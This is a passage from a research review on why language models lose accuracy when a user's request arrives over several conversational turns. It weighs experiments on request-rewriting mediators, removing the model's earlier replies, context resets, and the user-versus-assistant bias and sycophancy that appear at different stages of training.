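Liu and colleagues then argue that no model can fully infer a user's intent from the conversation alone, because people leave out information to save effort. The remaining uncertainty, which they write as the entropy $H(I_t \mid C_t)$, therefore stays high. A larger model learns the average user more precisely, but that doesn't help with a particular person. Liu and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be far lower for a model that can also draw on that person's past conversations, which show how the person tends to express themselves.

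### A mediator between user and assistant

Liu and colleagues added a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request.

The mediator learns from pairs of conversations. For five problems from each task, the researchers paired a sharded conversation in which the model had failed with the full prompt on which it had succeeded. In real use, the wording that finally worked after a user had tried several times would take the place of the full prompt. Another model compares the two and writes a short list of rules, which go into the mediator's instructions, so no model's weights change.

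The team tested this on the four right-or-wrong tasks, running each problem five times. They also put the details in a logical order so a confusing sequence couldn't explain the losses.

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

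(Liu and colleagues report 92.7 for GPT-5.2 in the full setting, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The gains were largest in tool calls, at 40 to 46 points. The reasoning model gained about as much as the others. The mediator also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five runs by 14 to 17 points. The researchers take this as evidence that unclear intent caused the instability, but it is weak evidence, because on tasks scored right or wrong, anything that makes most runs succeed will narrow the gap.

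The comparisons with other methods are more informative. For GPT-4o-mini, summarising the conversation raised the sharded average only from 53.6 to 54.7. Mem0, which stores facts about the user and retrieves them when needed, raised it to 56.5. If forgetting details were the model's only problem, both methods should have helped more. Giving the mediator the raw pairs instead of the rules worked about as well, but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

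### Rules for one user or for everyone

The mediator's success doesn't show that models need to know the individual user. One simulator played every user in the experiment, so there were no personal habits to learn, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's users behave much alike. The rules they print are also general. Under one rule, the mediator collects the numbers and relationships the user supplied and ignores the AI's responses. Under another, it assumes that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

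Rules like these would apply to many users. If a few sentences of general advice recover about 60% of the loss, a developer could presumably train a model to follow the same advice. This counts against the claim that better training can't close the gap.

### The claim of a constant 60% loss

Liu and colleagues support their claim about scale by reanalysing Laban and colleagues' results. They report that performance falls by about 60% whatever the model's size or family, and attribute the drop to an idea of the average user that all models share.

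Liu and colleagues appear to have mistaken the share of performance that models kept for the share lost. In the original results, the 15 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their full-setting performance, or 61% on average, so they lost between 34% and 50%, or 39% on average. Liu and colleagues give another figure, about 30%, in their introduction. In their own experiment, GPT-4o-mini lost 38%, GPT-5.2 47% and DeepSeek 36%.

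Even with the right numbers, the loss is roughly constant across models only when averaged over tasks. On tool calls, Llama 3.3 70B lost 25% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 65%. Both models received the same instructions, so if the loss came from a shared picture of the average user, it should have been similar for both.

### Whether the information is missing

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has given every detail, and models do nearly as well in the concatenated setting as in the full one. The final failure therefore can't come from missing information. The entropy argument itself leads to the same conclusion. The conversation contains all the user's messages $U_t$ plus the assistant's replies, and extra text can't make an ideal reader less certain on average:

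$$H(I_t \mid C_t) \le H(I_t \mid U_t).$$

If the user's messages are clear on their own, they are still clear to an ideal reader of the whole conversation, and a better model could in principle avoid any remaining misreading. The argument about missing information does apply to early turns, when the user hasn't said enough.

SQL may be a partial exception. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five of eight models, from different developers, scored 42% or 43% on sharded SQL tasks but at least 92% on the complete instructions. Liu and colleagues' three models also scored similarly on SQL, at 65% to 67% with the mediator. Scores this similar suggest a cause outside the models, perhaps details that the simulated user dropped or distorted when rephrasing them. But Laban and colleagues checked a sample of SQL conversations by hand and found that every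 message conveyed its detail in full.

### Silence as consent

Liu and colleagues respond to the point about missing information by arguing that the assistant's earlier answers can make a clear detail ambiguous. The model may take the detail as confirmation of its guess when the user meant it as a correction. A concatenated prompt contains no earlier guess to confirm.

The Georgia example shows how this could work. The assistant has planned two days in Tbilisi, and the user replies, "We'd like to avoid long drives." That fits either place. But if 90% of people who meant the American state would have objected by now, the lack of an objection is evidence for the country. The probability rises from 60% to

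$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 94\%.$$

If a user never objects, their silence is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 60%. The simulated user in the sharded test is close to this. Laban and colleagues saw it correct the assistant only rarely, and its prompt didn't encourage it to. Such a user would mislead a model that expects people to object.

Unclear intent can explain at most about half of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the experiment where Laban and colleagues restated every detail in a final message, that message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. This left nothing to infer about what the user wanted, yet the two models' scores rose only about halfway from their sharded to their concatenated levels. Some of that gain probably had other causes, because the message also made the details recent and put them in one place.

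Tack and colleagues found a smaller remaining gap with a newer model, GPT-5.5. In SQL conversations where the user switched tasks, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the user stated the task all at once.

Other results from the same study support Liu and colleagues. The simulated users signal the purpose of each message with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", and GPT-5.1's maths score fell by only one point when details arrived in stages. When the user switched tasks twice, GPT-5.1 misread the current request about a fifth of the time and solved only 87% of the problems. Inference of the user's intent and accuracy fell together, as the formula would predict if execution stayed the same.

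### What rewriting repairs

The mediator both makes the request explicit and keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies. Liu and colleagues' tables have no row for simply joining the user's messages into one prompt, so their results can't separate the two effects.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) makes that comparison. In its method, a separate model writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone. The assistant then gets the specification, a note of any earlier work that the separate model judged correct, and the latest message. On 107 sharded SQL tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the whole conversation, 63.6% with the shards joined into one message and 75.7% with the specification. With a faithful summary of the whole conversation, it scored 53.3%, no better than with the conversation itself, which matches Liu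 and colleagues' result for summaries. So spelling out the request helps with SQL beyond the gain from removing the old replies.

In maths, however, the model writing the specification had worked out the answer and included it in 47% of cases, and rewriting brought no gain in the rest. Liu and colleagues do not report checking for this, so some of their gain of 8 to 13 points in maths may come from the mediator solving the problem.

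In another experiment, the researchers let the model that wrote the specification read the assistant's replies too. Accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in maths, from 53% to 11% in Python and from 32% to 8% in SQL. These figures come from single runs on small sets of problems that the assistant had often failed before, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. But the user's messages were the same in both versions, so their vagueness can't explain the drop. Instructing the model to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. That fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' result, since their mediator reads both sides of the conversation and still helps. The results may differ because of the choice of problems, or because the assistant in this experiment still saw the old conversation alongside the new specification.

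Rewriting from the user's messages also fails for requests such as "sharpen sentence 2", which make no sense without the assistant's draft. In simulated customer-support calls, where the assistant's turns contained the results of earlier checks, no form of rewriting worked better than leaving the conversation unchanged.

### Whether a less passive user would help

If real users pushed back more than the simulated one, the sharded test would exaggerate the problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user said. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2% after it agreed. Users pushed back only about five percentage points more often when a language model judged the assistant to be wrong. Four of the five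 simulators Huang tested pushed back more than real users did, so a simulated user told to be more assertive could easily push back too often.

These were disputes about opinions and facts, and people may object more readily when an assistant has misunderstood their request. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents, most often because the agent had lost track of the context. Still, if only 20% of misunderstood users objected at a given turn, silence should raise the probability in the Georgia example from 60% to just 65%. A model that had learned how the average user behaves would therefore treat silence as weak evidence that it had understood the request.

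In some ways, real users are easier to help than the simulated user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users reveal 56% of the task in their first message, and that a third of their messages only repeat what they have already said. Repetition seems to help a little. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all earlier details at every turn, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3.

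In other ways, real users are harder to help. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a user simulator on about 344,000 real conversations and had it bring 65 maths and Python problems to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Part of the drop may not be the assistant's fault, because the trained simulator conveyed only about 76% of the necessary details, against 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that weren't in the original task. Those conversations left the intent open, which the sharded test is designed to prevent.

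Chen and colleagues made the simulated user more active without removing any information. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% on complete instructions to 55.4% on sharded ones. It dropped further, to 51.0%, when the user also asked two questions about a requirement without changing it. Accuracy was 49.9% when the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and 47.4% when the user rejected the change. After a rejection, 60% of the new errors contained the rejected content. Rejected proposals lowered accuracy, to 84.2%, even when the whole exchange was in a single message. The experiment shows models misreading intentions that users had stated plainly, but it doesn't show what timely objections would do, because these users never corrected the assistant's own assumptions.

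The best evidence on rewriting for real users comes from *Agentic Context Management*, which tested its method on real ChatGPT conversations. When GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the replies, it preferred the reply based on a rewritten specification to the one based on the full conversation about 84% of the time. But rewriting did no better than leaving the conversation alone when GPT-5 played both roles.

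## Whether the length of the history or the model's own answers do the damage

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, a model's input differs from a single complete prompt in three ways. It is longer, it spreads the user's details over several messages, and it contains the model's own earlier answers. Researchers can separate these differences by taking a finished conversation, changing only the assistant's earlier replies, and having the same model write the final answer again. If the final answers improve on average, the original replies had been making them worse.

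Researchers can vary the length and content of the model's earlier replies separately. Replacing each reply with a single word removes its content and nearly all of its length, while replacing it with equally long filler removes only the content. If length causes the failures, the single word should help and the filler should not. If content causes them, both should help about equally. If neither helps, the most likely cause is that the user's details are scattered across the conversation.

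### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, edited 350 real chats of five to ten rounds each. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered every user message after the first with five versions of the history:

- the full conversation
- the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each assistant reply
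- only the most recent exchange
- the user's messages with a placeholder for each assistant reply
- nothing before the current message

GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one based on the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality judgments and agreed with 74.

For three of the four models, answers were about as good with summaries or only the last exchange as with the full history. Placeholders worked as well for only one model, and deleting everything made the answers of all four clearly worse. Some of the assistant's text has to stay because real users often refer to it. For example, someone who has asked for references may write that the second one is not working.

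We can infer little from these results about the losses in the sharded test, because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history. The assistant replies in the chats also came from whichever model the user had talked to. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, two of the four did better with placeholders than with the full history.

The team also ran 103 sharded maths problems, which have checkable answers. Hiding the earlier replies recovered part of the loss. In one problem, Qwen3-4B had to work out how much John earns from planks cut from an 80-foot tree. Told only the height, it assumed the trunk was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated the volume. The invented diameter should have cancelled out later, but the model got the volume slightly wrong and carried the error through four more turns. It ended with 16.3 logs instead of 16,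 and answered $97.80. With its earlier replies hidden, it gave the correct answer of $96.

A model's earlier answer can lead it into an error even if that answer was correct when given. GPT-5.2 was asked how much tea there had been at a party, and correctly calculated four gallons from what it knew about four students. The user then mentioned 16 more students. GPT-5.2 took them as a replacement for the first four and answered 10.5 gallons. When its earlier replies were hidden, it added the two groups and got the correct answer, 12. The user's words were the same both times, so the model's own answer seems to have caused the kind of misreading that Liu and colleagues blame on unclear intent. But both problems are hand-picked illustrations, and a second attempt might have gone better even with the earlier replies visible.

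### Counting the errors that carry over

To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 flag replies harmed by an error, fabrication or stylistic habit from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 turns (14.3%). They then re-tested 96 flagged cases with the earlier replies replaced by filler of the same length, and the problem persisted in none of them. A long history alone is therefore not enough to produce these errors.

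The drop from 96 to zero probably overstates the effect of the edit. The team picked these turns because they contained errors, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the errors would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again without the edit. If that were true of 30% of them, to take a made-up figure, the edit would account for only the other 70%. Measuring the actual share requires a control in which the model answers again with its history unchanged.

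### Replaying the sharded test

Li and colleagues, who measured the 2026 gaps for GPT-5.6 Luna and four other models, ran such a control on a subset of their data. In their main experiment, they took 2,973 finished sharded conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose by .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041), from .550 to .577.

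The gap between full and sharded scores averaged .186 across the same five models. Removing everything the models had written earlier therefore recovered only about

$$\frac{0.027}{0.186} \approx 15\%$$

of the loss.

That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores for tool calls rose by .223, and all five models improved. Scores for Python fell by .133, and four of the five models got worse. Scores for SQL rose by .036, which could be chance. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149 across its tasks, while the other four models' scores rose.

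On the right-or-wrong tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Some of these changes would have happened on a second attempt without the edit. Chance affects the overall gain of .027 less, because that figure covers all the conversations, and chance gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

As a control, Li and colleagues took 40 Qwen3-14B conversations and compared the edited versions with a fresh final answer based on the unchanged history. The single-word version scored .358 higher than the fresh answer, and the version with filler of the original length scored .367 higher, so trying again can't explain the improvement. These gains are far larger than .027 because the team chose conversations in which the model had done badly, which left few good answers for the edits to make worse.

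### Short replies against long filler

Li and colleagues used a larger sample to compare lengths. Before seeing any results with long filler, they picked conversations from every combination of model and task, and 264 of these were usable. Replacing the earlier replies with one word raised scores by .069, and repeating that word to match the length of each original reply raised them by .068. The difference was −.001, with a confidence interval from −.039 to .035.

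This is the best evidence that, in conversations of this size, the content of earlier replies matters and their length hardly does. The team matched the lengths by counting words separated by spaces, so the number of tokens could still differ substantially. A word repeated hundreds of times may also be easier to ignore than ordinary prose. Still, if length caused most of the damage, restoring it should have cancelled much of the gain.

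*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) also separates the effects of length and content. With 16,000 tokens of unrelated text in its input, Gemini Flash kept 97% of its normal accuracy. With the same amount of earlier questions and answers on other subjects, and the task description only at the top, it kept 38%. Repeating the task description brought it back to 93%. The results at 32,000 tokens were nearly the same. The model seems to have lost track of its instructions among the other exchanges. This is a different problem from relying on an earlier wrong answer, but the number of tokens doesn't explain either one.

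### Why removing every reply recovers so little

Several things could limit the gain to 15%. One is that earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes. A model that has lost a Python draft that handles most cases correctly has to start again, which may be why Python scores fell.

The user's recorded messages may also depend on the replies that the edit removes. If the assistant asked whether to sort a list and the user answered "yes", the "yes" makes no sense once the question is removed. Li and colleagues replayed such messages unchanged and acknowledge that a real user would have written something else.

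Grading may partly explain the tool-call result. A model that has already written the call for one artist's songs may write only the call for the next artist, much as Llama gave only the calories in the muffins. The team graded only the last reply, so that answer would fail. When the model can't see its earlier call, it has more reason to write both.

The placeholder may do some harm too. *The Cost of Conversation*, the study that used questions about videos, compared deleting earlier replies with replacing them with "Noted." The table shows percentage accuracy for both edits, for restating the whole question at the end, and for planting a wrong answer in the history.

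| Model | Unedited | Replies deleted | "Noted." | Question restated | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

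Deleting the replies helped all six models, but replacing them with "Noted." cut Kimi's accuracy by more than half. Perhaps Kimi continued the pattern of saying almost nothing. If DeepSeek V3.2 reacted to "Acknowledged" in a similar way, part of its loss came from the replacement rather than from missing its own answers. Li and colleagues did not compare their placeholder with deletion, so this is a guess.

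The video study also avoids the problem of user messages that depend on the model's replies, because it gave the same clues in the same words and order whatever the model wrote. That may be why every model in the study improved when its replies were removed. GPT-4.1 gained 5.6 points, about half of the 10.7 points it lost on the full set of questions when clues came one by one instead of in a list. By the same comparison, LLaVA-Video-7B recovered only about a fifth of its loss. So removing the replies recovered only part of the loss, even when the user messages were fixed.

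### How much models trust an answer they find in the history

The last column of the table shows the effect of putting a wrong answer in the history, which lowered accuracy in all six models, from 2.2 points in GPT-4.1 to 28.9 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Putting the correct answer there instead raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 92.7% but GPT-4.1's to only 59.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B apparently repeated whatever answer was in the history, right or wrong, while GPT-4.1 mostly worked the question out again.

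The researchers also greyed out the video frames that showed the evidence and compared the effect with greying out the same number of other frames. Greying out the evidence reduced accuracy much less when the clues had arrived in stages than when they came in a single prompt. Deleting the models' earlier replies made this effect larger again in all seven models tested this way. The models were relying less on the video when their own replies were in the input, even though the frames were there throughout.

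Deleting the replies also moves the remaining text closer together, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers tested five open models with the replies hidden but everything else kept at its original position number. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points.

### Changing one reply at a time

Removing all the model's earlier replies also removes any that help, so Li and colleagues tried replacing one at a time. They took 237 sharded conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than on the full instruction. In each, they replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and let the model answer them afresh.

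In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score. In a typical conversation, though, 57.6% of the edits changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt.

The 63.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the team tried about six edits per conversation, and each was another chance to succeed by luck. Suppose that simply running the later turns again would improve the score 15% of the time. Six independent attempts would then produce at least one improvement in

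$$1 - 0.85^6 \approx 62\%$$

of conversations, without any reply being to blame. The 15% is invented, but luck clearly played some part. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice, with the randomness of the output at its minimum, only 43 helped, hurt or did nothing consistently in all three runs.

The comparison with the unedited control, which replays the later turns without the edit, is again more informative. In the same 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, editing one reply raised the score by .085 on average relative to this control, with a confidence interval from .027 to .154. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the control, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. A single earlier reply can therefore change the outcome, but the average effect is much smaller than that of replacing all the earlier replies, and no simple rule identifies the harmful ones. The effect of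 replacing a reply was almost unrelated to how close it was to the final request.

### No single trace inside the model

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of a harmful reply in Qwen3-14B's internal states, which they recorded at each of the user's later messages, with and without the edit. Within the same conversation, edits that improved the score changed these states more than edits that left the score unchanged.

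Other measurements showed no consistent pattern. The amount of attention the model gave a reply did not indicate whether the reply was harmful. Helpful edits shifted attention across the history in tool calls but not in the other tasks. The researchers then put the original internal state back into an edited run of the caption task to see whether the improvement would disappear, but the results were inconclusive. If a single attention fault caused all the failures, the results would probably have been more consistent, but the analysis covered only one model and mostly three tasks.

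It is also hard to predict from the conversation alone when earlier replies will help. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer an answer based on the full history, using the messages and details such as their length. Its F1 score was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Even so, using it to decide when to hide the replies kept more than 95% of the full history's performance with about 70% of the text. Selectively hiding replies can therefore reduce computation even though no one can yet reliably identify the harmful ones.

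### Restating what the user said

The opposite fix is to keep the assistant's replies and restate the user's details. Laban and colleagues did this either once, in a final message (recap), or at every turn (repetition). The table compares the two methods on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Model | Sharded | Repetition | Recap | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
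| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Repetition closed a third of the gap between the sharded and concatenated settings for GPT-4o-mini and a fifth for GPT-4o, while the recap closed about half.

Under both methods, the last user message contains every detail, so if scattered details were the only problem, repetition should have worked about as well as the recap. The recap also explicitly rejected the earlier solutions, which may have stopped the model from relying on them. But it also gave the model one more attempt, so the rejection can't explain all of the recap's 11-point advantage for GPT-4o.

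Warning the model in advance did much less. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, telling it that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask questions. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its Python score rose by almost seven points, but its score on tool calls fell by six. Asking questions helps a model little in the sharded test, so GPT-4o could gain little from that advice.

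Reducing randomness was no substitute either. Setting GPT-4o-mini's randomness to its minimum lowered unreliability in the full setting from 16.0 to 6.8. In the sharded setting, unreliability stayed at about 50 unless the researchers also reduced the simulated user's randomness, and even then it was 30.5, similar to GPT-4o's. If a model builds on its early guesses, making them more predictable will not stop it from building on a wrong one.

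### Starting again with a clean history

A reset changes both the user's and the model's side of the conversation. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) had a model combine everything the user had said into one prompt and answer it in a new session, without the earlier replies. The conversation then continued from that answer.

Their system triggers a reset when the model becomes less certain. For each token $i$ of a reply, it calculates the entropy

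$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The system averages it over the whole reply and resets the conversation if the average has risen by more than a set amount since the previous turn.

Khalid and colleagues report that, across five of the sharded tasks, resets raised GPT-4o's score from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it scored with all the details in one prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 44.3 to 71.8, compared with 73.8 for the single prompt. On the same tasks, the recap raised the two models' scores only to 66.3 and 57.7.

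But resets can't account for all of that improvement. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 user messages, and each problem had about six messages, so at most 12% of its conversations included a reset. Even if all of those conversations went from complete failure to complete success, the average would rise by 12 points, and the reported gain is 24. For GPT-4o-mini, the maximum is about 21 points and the reported gain is 27.5. The researchers took their sharded baseline scores from Laban and colleagues' paper instead of running that condition themselves, so differences between the two set-ups may account for the rest.

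A comparison within their own system is more trustworthy. Llama 3.1 8B reset much more often, about once every five messages. On 50 tool-call problems, resets triggered by uncertainty added 12.5 points, resets at fixed intervals added 8.5, and resets at random moments added 4.5. Timing seems to matter, but even random resets helped. These results don't show which part of the reset helped, because each reset both removes the assistant's replies and puts the user's details in one place.

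Khalid and colleagues also acknowledge that a reset can discard a name or a step of reasoning that the assistant introduced and the conversation still needs.

### What the edits leave open about training

These experiments rule out length as the main cause of the losses in the sharded test, since models did as well with equally long filler as with a single word. Length could still be a main cause in longer conversations, such as Sinha and colleagues' running sums, where length and self-conditioning both reduced accuracy.

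Editing the conversation also can't show why a model relies on its own earlier text, because an edit changes the input, not the model. Pretraining alone could produce the habit. SFT could strengthen it, because the earlier replies in example conversations are mostly good and later replies can safely build on them. Preference training could also strengthen it if raters seldom see a reply that abandons an earlier mistake.

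The differences between models make a purely architectural explanation unlikely. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B both generate text from everything in their input, but a planted wrong answer lowered one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 29. Model size may explain some of this gap, and training probably explains some too. If training does contribute, it could also reduce models' reliance on their earlier answers, but a model that learned to ignore all its earlier replies would ignore good drafts as well as bad guesses.

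## At which stage of training the failures appear

Researchers can compare versions of a model from before and after each stage of training to find out when it began relying on its own earlier answers.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on when the failures should appear.

| Explanation | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
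| Single-turn preference training | Few failures | Few failures | Failures appear or grow | No clear change |
| Too little conversation in the data | Weak in conversation | Still weak if most examples have one turn | Little change without added conversations | Little change |
| Poor use of long inputs | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Building on earlier output | Already present | May grow | May grow | Smaller if the model works out each answer afresh |
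| Unclear user messages | Misreads requests | Misreads requests | Misreads as often, may guess more | Misreads requests |

The predictions are about the gap between a model's score on a complete instruction and its score in conversation. Only the preference-training explanation requires this gap to be clearly larger after preference training than after SFT, so comparing those two stages is most informative. Training usually raises both scores, so a model can get better at conversation while its gap grows.

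### Why base models are hard to test

A base model has not learned a chat format. Given the markers that separate user and assistant turns, it may continue the user's message or write something unrelated, so a low score may mean that the model never attempted the task.

Researchers can help a base model answer a question by writing the start of the answer. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave base models openings such as "The color of the chair is" and let them write at most ten more tokens. This method works for a one-word answer but not for a program developed over six turns.

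The usual alternative is to put a few example conversations in the prompt. But a base model will probably copy whether the assistant in those examples answers at once or asks questions, so the examples partly determine the result.

Base models are also inconsistent when they get all the instructions at once. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the base version of Olmo 3 7B solved 56% of GSM8K's school maths problems in a single attempt, while the version trained to reason solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, both solved at least 94%. The base model already has high aptitude and high unreliability, as the sharded test uses those terms, so splitting the instructions could not make it much less reliable.

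### When the user and the assistant disagree

Pan and colleagues wanted to know whose word a model takes when the two sides of a conversation conflict. In a typical test, the user says that the chair is green, the assistant says that it is yellow, and they disagree about a plate as well. The user then asks what colour the chair is. Other conversations assign numbers to letters. Nothing outside the conversation makes either answer right, and each side speaks last equally often, so a model that simply repeats the latest statement shows no bias. The score is

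$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match each side. It runs from −1 (always the assistant) to 1 (always the user).

The study covered 52 models, although its tables list only 50. Most instruction-tuned models (those trained to be assistants) sided with the user, while base models and reasoning models were close to neutral on average. The reasoning models are versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The scores below are averages across the colour and number tests, calculated from the published shares of answers.

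| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The change is large in Llama and modest in the biggest Qwen model, whose base version already leaned towards the user. Base models got extra help with starting an answer, but this can't explain the difference in Llama. When Pan and colleagues gave every model the same opening words, the log probability of the user's colour exceeded that of the other colour by 0.07 in the base Llama model and by 7.76 in the instruction-tuned one.

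Among commercial models, GPT-4o had the strongest bias, at about 0.78. DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost exactly neutral, although neither is a reasoning model and both presumably went through preference training. A model's results can also differ between the two tests, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5, for example, leaned slightly towards the assistant on numbers (−0.12) and strongly towards the user on colours (0.71).

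To look for the cause, the researchers further trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DPO on either of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, raised the bias towards the user in both models. SFT on any of three sets of worked solutions lowered it in both, and two of those sets contained long reasoning from other models. Training on a dataset designed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, made little difference.

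This is good evidence that preference data can increase the bias, but not that the bias begins with preference training. Both models had already completed their developers' full training, and Pan and colleagues did not test a version that had received only SFT. They also changed the training method along with the data, using DPO for the preference data and SFT for the reasoning data.

DPO has no built-in tendency to favour the user. When the researchers used it to train models on their own conversations about colours and numbers, they could move the bias either way by choosing whose statement the preferred reply repeated. The shift carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy. The models' scores in maths, instruction following and general knowledge barely changed.

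### Siding with the user while keeping a wrong guess

These results suggest that preference training does not cause every failure in conversation. In the sharded test, models seem to rely too much on their own earlier answers. If preference training makes them favour the user's words over their own, it should help them abandon those answers when they are wrong.

The two findings are compatible, because the user and the assistant contradict each other in the bias test but rarely do in a sharded conversation. When Qwen3-4B invented a ten-inch trunk for John's tree, the user never mentioned the diameter, so even a model that always sided with the user could have kept the invented figure. When users do contradict what came before, newer models mostly follow them, as GPT-5.5 did when Tack and colleagues had the user revise details.

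The bias score is also relative. It shows whether the model favors the user or its own earlier answers when the two conflict, but not how strongly either influences the new answer. Training could make a model more responsive to everything in the conversation, including its earlier answers, and the model could still favor the user in a direct conflict.

A bias towards the user neither rules out nor explains a model's reliance on its earlier answers. Finding the source of that reliance requires a test in which the earlier answer attributed to the model is wrong and the user offers no alternative.

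### Misleading cues before and after assistant training

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in July 2026, reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the wrong option. One of the seven cues was a fake earlier answer attributed to the model itself. Others included a user saying "I think the answer is C" and worked examples with wrong labels.

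In four of five model families, the base model almost never switched. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a finished assistant. The finished OLMo 2 7B followed a fake earlier answer presented as its own about 99% of the time. OLMo 2's intermediate versions are public, so the researchers could see when the change happened. Of the questions it could answer without a cue, the model switched on 5.3% as a base model and 57.7% after SFT. No later stage brought as large a change. The researchers conclude that training after pretraining largely shapes how readily a model switches.

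Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, with 5,580 switches as a base model and about 3,680 as an assistant. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which might be why its base version already behaved like an assistant, though the July study could not test this.

Three months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, showed that the comparison had been misleading. It tested base and finished models in both chat format and plain text. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned for the cued option, using only questions that both versions could answer without a cue.

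| Model | Chat format, base | Chat format, finished | Plain text, base | Plain text, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |

In chat format, Llama seems to acquire the weakness during assistant training, but in plain text its base model was already worse than the finished assistant. Assistant training significantly reduced switching in four of the six models and raised it only in OLMo 2. That increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote instead of its probabilities for each letter.

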